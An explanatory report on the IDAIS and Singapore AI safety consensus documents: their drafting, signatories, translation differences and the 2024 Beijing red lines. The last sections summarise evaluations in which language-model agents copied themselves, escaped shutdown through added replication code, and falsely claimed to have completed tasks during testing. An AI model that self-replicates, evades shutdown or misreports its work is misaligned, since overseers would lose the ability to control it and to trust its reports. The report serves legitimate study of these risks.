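# Scientists' consensus statements on AI safety: how they are agreed, what they say and what they leave open

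## The documents, their authors and the terms they use

Since 2023, AI scientists from China, North America, Europe and Singapore have met repeatedly to write joint documents on how to keep advanced AI safe. Most of these documents belong to one of two series. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings of a few dozen people, mainly senior Chinese and Western scientists, who sign a short statement addressed to governments and AI developers. The Singapore Consensus is a long report on research priorities. More than a hundred researchers, company staff and officials worked on it at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, and a second conference in May 2026 led to a new edition.

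Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The partners were Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, the US non-profit that now hosts the series. The Forum began inside FAR AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

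Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the earlier Pugwash Conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and helped prepare several arms control treaties.

### How a consensus statement differs from other texts

A consensus statement is a text that a group of experts drafts and publishes as its shared view. It shows what everyone in the group could accept, but not how many of them wanted to go further. A survey, by contrast, counts individual answers and so shows how divided opinion is.

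Most people who are asked to sign a petition or open letter can only accept the text or decline it. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called in a letter for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, as bdnews24 reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, and both have also signed IDAIS statements.

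The parties to an intergovernmental declaration are states. SecurityWeek's *Countries at a UK Summit Pledge to Tackle AI’s Potentially ‘Catastrophic’ Risks* reports that delegates from 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed one at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 states and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, but China does not appear on the UK government's list of signatories. Two months earlier, Chinese scientists and company heads had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing. Scientists can evidently stay in contact when their governments do not sign the same document, though their signatures do not commit any state to anything.

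The International AI Safety Report is an evidence review. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for it because, as its lead writer Stephen Clare told China Daily, they faced many questions about AI and had little agreement on the technical facts. The first edition came out in January 2025, an interim update followed in October 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the known safeguards work, but makes no specific policy recommendations. The 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It covers risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

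More than thirty people write the report, with Bengio as chair. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees, and the writers adopt comments where they see fit. Nobody signs the report as a personal opinion, and it carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or the governments behind it. Accounts give the government panel's size as both "29" and "over 30" because 29 nations nominated a member, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The 29 nations include China but not the United States, although many American researchers wrote or advised on the report.

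What Bengio says about policy depends on the type of document. He chairs a report that recommends no policy. Speaking for himself in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that reaching an international agreement is in countries' rational interest. As a signatory of the IDAIS statements, he has repeatedly asked governments for specific rules.

In the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews the evidence, and the Consensus lists the research that scientists want done next. They limit the Consensus to technical research and exclude AI policy research. In SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers of the 2025 conference called the first edition a living document, open to further comment.

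### The terms

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks. It includes chatbots and the language models behind them, as well as models that also handle images, audio or the movements of robots. It does not include a self-driving car's software, which has only one job. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so what a statement about it refers to depends on the statement's date. The frontier systems that worried the signatories in 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026.

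An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on websites or hand part of the work to other agents. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent may have acted on its mistake before anyone looks.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output. Anyone who has them can run the model without supervision and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that estimate holds, an ability that a company now offers only to users who pass identity checks could be available in a model that anyone can download within about a year.

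Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way of regaining it. The Singapore reports use "control" alone in a more modest sense, to mean monitoring a system once it exists and intervening when it misbehaves. If a monitor misses an error but staff notice an hour later and switch the system off, control in this sense has failed, but there has been no loss of control.

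"Verification" causes the most confusion, because engineers and arms control experts use it for different tasks. Engineers use it to mean showing that a system meets its specification, the exact statement of what the system should do. They distinguish this from validation, which means checking whether the specification was right. In treaty language, verification means checking that what a developer or a state says about its AI is true. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 used it in this sense when they called for research into systems that would make such safety claims trustworthy, as the organisers explained in IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

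The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses "verification" in two senses. System verification means showing that a model meets its specification, for example that it refuses to help design pathogens even when users try to trick it. Claim verification means letting an outsider, such as a foreign government, check whether the developer ran those tests at all, and whether it ran them on the model it later released. Succeeding at one does not accomplish the other. The glossary gives the first, engineering sense, while elsewhere in the document Bengio and colleagues ask for hardware that would let companies or states prove that they are keeping their commitments without exposing trade secrets.

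### The meetings from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Place | Organiser | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (statement: 31 October) | Ditchley Park, near Oxford ("IDAIS-Oxford") | Four convening scientists, with CHAI, FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation | 19 signatories, mostly academics | Joint action on research and regulation |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Safe AI Forum | 24 signatories, including heads of Chinese AI companies | Red lines: things no AI system should do |
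| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 31 signatories, including a former head of state | AI safety as a global public good |
| 26 April 2025 (report: May 2025) | Singapore | Government of Singapore | Over 100 people from universities, companies and governments | Priorities for technical safety research |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 signatories, including staff of Chinese and US AI companies | Deception by AI systems |
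| 17–19 April 2026 | London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Scientists and governance experts | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |
| 18–19 May 2026 (report: July 2026) | Singapore | Government of Singapore | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries | Updated research priorities; practices for AI agents |

The sources disagree on two of these dates. IDAIS lists the first dialogue under 31 October 2023, but CHAI published the statement that day, and its release says the meeting took place "earlier this month". The report dates the 2026 conference to 18–19 May, while *International Scientific Exchange*, a page by IMDA, the Singapore agency that organised it, gives 17–19 May. Singapore AISI's announcement of the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), is dated 8 May 2025.

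### The London statement of April 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) published the statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang* (2026). The statement concerns what terrorists, criminals and lone individuals could do with AI. The scientists argue that AI lowers the skill such people need for an attack and increases the damage they can do. They ask states to recognise this as a common threat and work together to prevent attacks, and they say that the United States and China have a particular responsibility.

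The London signatories forecast that within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity will have access to certain cyberattack capabilities that until now required the resources of a state. They consider some damage likely whatever anyone does, because preparation started late. As evidence they point to frontier systems that find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. In the report of the Singapore conference, held a month later, Bengio and colleagues write that scientists broadly expect attack capabilities at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, to spread and cause disruption within months. The London forecast runs until April 2027, but it will be hard to check because the signatories did not say which state-level capabilities they had in mind.

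The scientists' main proposal is that governments and developers jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to be tested before release, and the developer would delay wider access while defenders repaired the weaknesses the model could find. The scientists want this in a "legal compact" because they do not think voluntary promises are enough. They add that delay matters most for open-weight models, whose release is irreversible. Other proposals include identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, the exchange of threat information between countries, and public money for replacing old, insecure software.

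The signatories see biology following the same course more slowly. They report that within two years, AI systems went from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and finding out why an experiment failed. For untrained people attempting the laboratory work itself, they claim only that AI could help with some of the steps as of mid-2025. They still want developers to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to vetted users until broader defences exist, and governments to make screening of DNA synthesis orders mandatory. For open-weight models, they recommend removing hazardous biological material from the training data, which they expect to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but not stop it.

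Loss of control, a central worry in the Beijing and Shanghai statements, comes up only in the closing paragraph, as one of the wider risks for which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning. The subject may have changed partly because AI-enabled attacks were already happening. The new subject is also convenient, because the US and Chinese governments can both oppose hackers and terrorists without giving anything up, and the statement contains no request about the cyberattacks that states themselves carry out.

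The two language versions differ in places. The English text ends by referring to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese, which AIR presents as the official translation, refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The versions of the first 2023 statement also differ. In English the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese sentence says that it will. Neither difference changes a recommendation, but anyone quoting the exact wording of a joint statement should check which language it comes from.

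### The people behind several documents at once

According to the lists IDAIS published, six people signed all four of its statements from 2023 to 2025: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR AI. Eight of the fourteen steering committee members for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed at least one of those statements. Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, is also in the report's writing group, and the Consensus takes many of its research proposals from the report.

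Agreement between these documents is therefore weak evidence that separate groups of experts have reached the same view. The contributor list in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is a better sign of breadth. It includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as officials from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. The list gives people and their affiliations, so it does not show that any company has endorsed the text.

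## How participants are chosen and how a text is agreed

Everyone who signs an IDAIS statement accepts the whole text. The people named in the Singapore Consensus attended a conference and could comment on a draft, so they are much less committed to the final wording. In both cases, the value of the agreement depends on whom the organisers invited and who had final say over the text.

### From invitation to signature at the IDAIS meetings

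The organisers of IDAIS publish the names of signatories but no criteria for inviting them. The closest thing to a set of rules is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who run such meetings. It advises picking participants who will engage constructively, for example because they are keen to work with others on making AI safer. Heide had just taken part in the first dialogue, and the guide came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as that dialogue's statement.

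The guide concerns a format that diplomats call track II, in which participants may have close contacts in government but speak for themselves. Guest and colleagues wanted mostly technical people, from at least American and Chinese institutions. They thought people from third countries would also help, because a meeting of two rivals easily turns into a contest. They advised against letting outsiders learn who said what. If the whole group gets stuck, facilitators can split it into working groups, where it may be easier to find a position everyone can share. Guest and colleagues also warned against dwelling on military uses of AI, because governments tend to see these as a contest that only one side can win. They also warned against sharing technical details that would help others build stronger systems.

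This advice does not show how anyone ran the IDAIS meetings, but several details match it. FAR AI organised and facilitated the first dialogue, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The guide recommends non-partisan funding, and the Safe AI Forum says it takes no money from AI companies. IDAIS went further than the guide on publicity. Guest and colleagues suggested that organisers consider publishing a summary, so that experts in each country would know that the other country's experts were worried too, while IDAIS publishes recommendations with names attached.

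Who signs depends partly on where the meeting takes place. Four of the 19 signatories CHAI lists for the first statement worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute with state funding. BAAI was the local partner for the Beijing dialogue five months later, where 13 of the signatories, about half the total, worked in China. They included the chief executives of the AI companies Zhipu AI and RealAI, and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

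The meetings are short. The first ran from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology. The statement was published eleven days later, so the participants could still have edited it after the meeting. FAR AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists in Beijing spent the first day comparing research agendas and possible forms of regulation, and that the day's discussion ended in a consensus statement. In Venice, drafting took the first half of the event, according to FAR AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The London participants drafted and signed their statement over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

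The Venice statement is more than a thousand words long and describes three international mechanisms in some detail. About thirty people could hardly have written it from scratch in half a meeting, so somebody probably brought a draft or at least a list of proposals. The organisers' accounts do not name a drafter.

The statement from the first dialogue resembles an "overarching plan" that Guest and colleagues described for organisers to consider putting up for discussion. The plan was to license the most advanced training runs, require safety tests before release, and track large clusters of AI chips. The signatories asked for mandatory registration of powerful models, independent audits, and government monitoring of large data centres. Registering a model is a milder duty than obtaining a licence, but the measures are otherwise similar. Guest and colleagues added that their plan resembled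 proposals in two papers by leading researchers in the field, so the Chinese signatories may have agreed to a package that was already familiar in Western AI governance circles. Their agreement would still be real, and Guest and colleagues told organisers to let participants shape the outcome.

A signature also does not prove that the signatory helped to write the text. Three Chinese signatories of the Venice statement took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang: AI safety is a "global public good"* (2024): the former diplomat Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng. Three other signatories joined on the second day: Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards. The scientists had already worked on the statement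 and presented it to them. For the three who joined late, the procedure must have been closer to signing a petition than to joint drafting.

After drafting a statement, the scientists present it to people in power. In Beijing they did so on the second day, to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. They did the same with the Shanghai statement. FAR AI reported that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" but named none of them, so it is certain only that they were willing to hear the proposals.

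Participants have said little about the drafting. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed in Beijing, spoke of "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK. Bengio called the same meeting "an extraordinary opportunity" to bring Chinese and Western experts together. Such comments do not show which proposals failed or who opposed them. Participants promised confidentiality, so this is unsurprising, but it means outsiders cannot tell how difficult it was to reach agreement.

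### One statement in two languages

IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese. Tsinghua AIR printed both Venice texts on one page and labelled the English "original" and the Chinese "official translation". The IDAIS statements lack the clause that treaties usually have on which language versions are authentic, so these labels are the only guide to which text should prevail.

The English and Chinese Venice texts contain the same three main proposals, and most sentences correspond closely, but they differ on the timing of a central demand. The English summary calls on developers to make a high-confidence safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, "prior to deploying" a model above certain capability thresholds. The corresponding Chinese sentence calls for the safety case once a model passes the threshold, without saying that it must come before deployment.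 Both texts mention that timing further down, but only as something states "could require".

The Chinese version translates "safety case" poorly. The summary uses a word for "argument", but the main text uses a literal rendering that suggests an example or instance, and then "safety report" everywhere else. "Safety report" is too weak because a developer can file a report without arguing that its system is safe. The Chinese version does keep the sentence that defines the requirement, including the condition that the case must convince the scientific community.

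Smaller differences affect the tone. In English, many experts believe that AI will match or surpass human intelligence "imminently", while in Chinese they expect this "sooner" than the coming decades. The signatories write in English that testing and assurance before deployment are not sufficient, meaning that monitoring must follow, but in Chinese they criticize present practice, writing that *current* measures before deployment are far from adequate. They hope for "truly global governance" in English and "effective" global governance in Chinese.

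The Chinese versions are sometimes stricter than the English, which makes it less likely that somebody softened them for officials in Beijing. In the English version of the 2023 statement, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines. The Chinese version adds that they must do this to obtain the regulator's approval, which is closer to a licensing system. Hurried translation explains the differences better than bargaining does. The Venice translator rendered "responsible scaling policies", the name some companies give to their own safety rules, as a Chinese phrase meaning roughly "policies for being in charge of expansion", apparently without recognising the term.

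The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define "non-state actors" differently, which could matter in a negotiation. The English version published by AIR defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. A footnote in the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private firm that hacks foreign networks under a government contract would therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

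Bengio, Yao and 17 others used the phrase "global public good" for AI safety in the English text of the first statement, a year before the Venice text. Noema nevertheless called the Venice text the first-ever consensus of leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. The Chinese version of the first statement used "the common interest of the world", whereas the Venice translator chose the standard Chinese economics term for something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it.

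### How the Singapore Consensus takes shape

According to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft before the conference, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and thirteen existing research agendas. Some of the agendas came from companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and some from government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. All conference participants received the draft and commented on it in writing and in person, and the drafters revised it several times. Singapore announced the result twelve days after the conference, so the draft must have settled the structure and most of the topics before anyone arrived.

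The thirteen agendas did not share a vocabulary, so the drafters had to choose one. They added a glossary and said they were only explaining their own usage, not claiming that their definitions were better than others. Participants who preferred a different meaning of "alignment" or "verification" could therefore accept the document without giving up their own.

The 2026 edition updates the 2025 text. Its three lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. A steering committee of fourteen and the conference participants commented on the draft. The writers also had more time, since the report came out about two months after the conference.

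The contributor lists allow some comparisons between the two editions:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 8 | 14 |
| of whom at organisations based in China | 2 | 5 |
| of whom earlier signatories of an IDAIS statement | 6 | 8 |
| Countries represented at the conference | 11 | 13 |
| US-owned AI developers with staff on the list | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
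| Large Chinese AI companies with staff on the list | none | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| Time from conference to publication | 12 days | about two months |

The 2025 list included people from most of the leading American developers but nobody from a large Chinese AI company. China's contributors came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and two state-backed laboratories that train their own models, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) partly corrects this imbalance, listing one person from each of four Chinese companies and two from CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. It lists nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Zhipu AI, although all three release powerful open-weight models and the document has a section on the safety of such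 models.

All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed on for 2026. The six new members include Yao; Bowen Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Turnover was much higher among ordinary contributors. About a fifth of the 94 people listed simply as contributors in 2026 were also on the 2025 list. The committee therefore provided continuity, while most of the new contributors commented on a text whose framework an earlier group had settled.

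### The go-betweens

A few small organisations connect the two series, and their staff do much of the work of setting the scientists' agenda.

The 2025 Singapore list included two people from Concordia AI as ordinary contributors. A year later, its head, Brian Tse, sat on the steering committee, Galeev was a lead writer, and two of their colleagues worked in the secretariat, one of them also as a writing coordinator. No other Chinese organisation has a comparable share in the writing.

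The Safe AI Forum hosts IDAIS, and its staff also sign the statements and contributed to both Singapore editions. It prepares for the meetings partly through visits. Tsinghua IIIS reported that Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, and discussed AI safety with Yao and other experts. Such talks could let the two sides test a proposal before anyone has to take a position on it in front of thirty others, though Tsinghua did not say whether the London text came up.

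The third go-between is a government agency, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which organised both conferences and supplied writing coordinators for both editions. One of its senior officials, Ong Chen Hui, signed the Venice statement before contributing to the two Singapore texts. In 2023, Guest and colleagues named Singapore as a suitable place for such meetings because it has fairly good relations with the United States and China.

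At least 17 people on the 2025 Singapore list and at least 13 on the 2026 list had already signed an IDAIS statement. The Singapore lists are much longer than any IDAIS list, so these people were a minority of the contributors, but they were a majority of the committee in both years.

### What "consensus" means in each case

The word can mean that everyone agrees, that nobody objects strongly enough to block the text, or that the drafters think most people agree.

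Consensus in an IDAIS statement means that everyone who signed it agreed to the text. A participant who disagrees can decline to sign, and the published list will still show complete agreement. The organisers do not publish a list of everyone who attended, so readers cannot tell how many declined. The people named did still accept a specific text, and journalists or colleagues can hold them to it.

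The Singapore documents relied on the drafters' judgement of what counted as consensus. The 2025 drafters aimed to combine "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and the 2026 edition uses the same wording. They did not define "broad". Neither edition contains a vote, a minority opinion or a list of rejected proposals. The documents list the conference participants who contributed to the process and note that their views are their own, not necessarily those of their organisations. The contributors do not declare that they endorse the whole text, so a researcher who persuaded the drafters to change one paragraph but disliked the rest would still be listed.

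IMDA officials wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the 2025 Consensus reflects the shared priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. The procedure supports a weaker claim, that over 100 experts had the chance to object and the drafters believed the remaining text was widely acceptable. It doesn't establish how closely those experts read the text. The executive summary that Casper and Mindermann published in 2026 misdates a 2025 paper on cooperation between AI rivals to 2005, an error that remained after every round of comments.

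By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, requires governments to agree on the wording of its summaries for policymakers. Scientists write the chapters, and government delegates then go through the summary line by line, with scientists present to stop changes that contradict the chapters. Governments can still remove content, as they did in 2014 when they cut charts that sorted emissions by countries' income from the summary on cutting emissions. But a government that has approved every line cannot easily dismiss the findings afterwards. If governments cannot agree, IPCC rules require the panel to explain the differing views and, on request, record them.

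No government has approved the IDAIS statements or the Singapore Consensus in this way. The scientists can therefore write in weeks what might take delegates years, and they can ask for things that governments dislike. However, governments have no obligation to follow the text.

The International AI Safety Report falls between these models. Its panel of government nominees cannot veto a sentence, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for the content of the first edition. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also list reviewers from more than twenty civil society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and NASSCOM, the association of India's software industry. Responsibility for the Singapore Consensus is harder to assign, because the committee, the writing coordinators and the participants all contributed to it.

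### Did the organisers invite people who already agreed?

People who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risks from AI are likely to believe in such risks already. If so, their agreement reflects how the organisers chose participants and is weak evidence of what AI scientists in general think.

Good evidence supports this objection. Guest and colleagues recommended inviting people who were keen to improve AI safety. Two of the four people who convened the first dialogue, Bengio and Russell, had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised that letter. Its president, Max Tegmark, signed the first IDAIS statement and sat on both Singapore committees. The 2026 Singapore list includes seven people from the institute, one of them also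 at Oxford, compared with six from the five American developers combined.

The Chinese side has a similar history. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of concerned scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures later joined international forums and publications, including the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Such participants already share the worry of the Western scientists they meet, so their agreement is not very surprising.

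Defenders of the documents can point out that the Singapore lists include not only company staff and officials but also researchers who work mainly on harms that AI already causes, such as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who contributed to both editions. But the lists do not include the best-known sceptic, Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and considers the fear of extinction greatly exaggerated. Sceptics can also agree on research priorities without conceding much, because someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control can still want better tests of what it does.

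The company heads who signed in Beijing are a better answer to the objection, because they had something to lose. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and to carry the burden of proving that their systems would not cross the red lines. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, was therefore asking for rules that would bind his own company. He may have signed because he did not expect anyone to impose them. Even so, a shared fear of catastrophe is not enough to explain why a businessman would sign.

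The objection is strongest against statements about how dangerous AI is. When 19 invited people say that AI may pose an existential risk, they add almost nothing to the evidence for that risk, and a survey of researchers would be a better guide to opinion in the field. The objection is weaker against the finding that prominent scientists in rival countries can accept the same detailed proposals, because people who were already worried can still disagree about audits, registration or who should enforce a rule.

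Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than their American counterparts, and thought this might limit what they could say. If so, a Chinese participant's signature is weaker evidence of what they privately believe. But it may give foreign governments useful information about which proposals a well-connected Chinese scientist can support in public.

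## Red lines: the 2024 Beijing list and whether AI systems have crossed it

The 24 people who signed the Beijing statement in March 2024 wanted governments to agree on a short list of things that no AI system should do or be able to do. They drew five red lines, called the list non-exhaustive and planned to build on it at later dialogues. The text IDAIS published gives each line only a sentence or two. The signatories' worries are clear enough, but anyone deciding whether a particular model had crossed a line would first have to define several of the words.

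### The five lines and their open words

The longest entry concerns replication and improvement. The signatories wanted no system to be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and they counted building a new system of similar or greater ability as well as making an exact copy. Testers would have to find out whether a system can produce a working copy of itself, or a successor at least as capable, without human help. The entry has no qualifiers of degree, but "assistance" is vague. People always supply the computers and electricity, so somebody has to decide how much help counts. Read literally, "approval and assistance" means that a system must need both a person's permission and a person's help. A system that copies itself on command without further help has therefore crossed the line.

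On power seeking, the signatories wrote that no AI system should take actions "to unduly increase its power and influence", which leaves open what counts as undue. For example, an agent that rents a second server to finish a job on time gains a little power, and its user may welcome this. To distinguish such cases from what the signatories feared, an evaluator would need records of what agents do in real use and some idea of how much access and money each task required.

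The weapons line covers systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Researchers can measure such an increase with a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the AI and another with only the internet. The tasks have to be harmless ones that need similar skills, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Even a clear result would leave open how large an increase is "substantial" and whose ability matters, since a model could help a biology student a great deal without helping a state laboratory at all.

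An AI system crosses the red line on cyberattacks if it can autonomously carry out attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Testers can count how often a system breaks into a practice network, but no money is lost there, so they would have to estimate what the same attack would cost a real victim. That depends on the victim's defences and on what it stores. The signatories also did not say how large a loss must be to count as serious, and a loss that is minor for a bank could put a small firm out of business.

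The deception line is narrower than its title suggests, covering only systems that can "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about the other four lines. A chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not cross it. It is unclear how often a system would have to mislead people to do so "consistently". Measuring this kind of deception is difficult because testers need some independent way of knowing what the model can do, and a successful deception looks like a reassuring test result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a mild version of the problem while testing replication skills. AISI's *RepliBench* reports that some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others noticed that their environment was simulated and refused to continue. A tester who treated those failures as proof of inability would have underestimated the models.

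### What a system can do and what it does

The signatories used the words "be able to" in the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception, so a system crosses those lines by having the ability, even if it never uses it. The red line on power seeking limits actions. The one on weapons falls somewhere in between, because a model that knows a great deal about pathogens but never answers questions about them doesn't increase anyone's ability to design weapons.

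Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, draw the same distinction between a model's ability to replicate itself, which they call "capability", and its tendency to use that ability, which they call "propensity". They test only capability. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also treats capabilities and behaviours as different kinds of unacceptable risk.

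Developers can test whether a system exceeds a limit on ability before they release it and before it causes harm. But such a limit rules out a lot of useful software. To copy itself, a system has to move large files to another computer, install missing programs and start a server, and companies want coding agents that can do all of these. A limit on behaviour lets people keep these skills, but the first clear evidence of a violation may be the violation itself, which would be too late for some of these risks.

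The signatories do not seem to have settled whether the red lines should limit what AI systems can do or what they actually do. The deception line refers to a system's "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines. This makes little sense for the replication line, which limits capability, because a system capable of crossing it has already done so. The phrase works only if crossing a line means actually doing the forbidden thing. The organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* presents the list as a ban on developing systems that *can* seek power, whereas the statement itself limits power-seeking actions. Almost any capable agent can seek power if someone tells it to, so the organisers' version is much stricter.

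### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested replication more directly than most of the other abilities on the list, and this work began before the Beijing statement. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI system's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the outside world. Their team later became METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later tested their own models on parts of this process and reported that the models could do only a few of the key steps.

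Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai disagreed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, started it in the folder containing its own files, and told it to replicate itself on the same machine. A trial succeeded if a second copy was running at the end and did not depend on the original. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model after identifying it as a possible obstacle to the copy.

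Pan and colleagues also reported that a system could escape shutdown by copying itself first. But for that test they had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the system to replicate. The result shows what a malicious person could set up, but not that the model would copy itself to avoid shutdown without being ordered to.

In a larger and harder follow-up test, the same group asked 32 systems, each built on a different model, to copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Each system had to log in to a service to obtain a separate virtual machine, move its files there, work out which software was missing and start the copy. The testers supplied the login details but no instructions for the rest. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded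 in seven. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to do better (correlation 0.69). According to Pan and colleagues, models may have had the ability as early as June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting.

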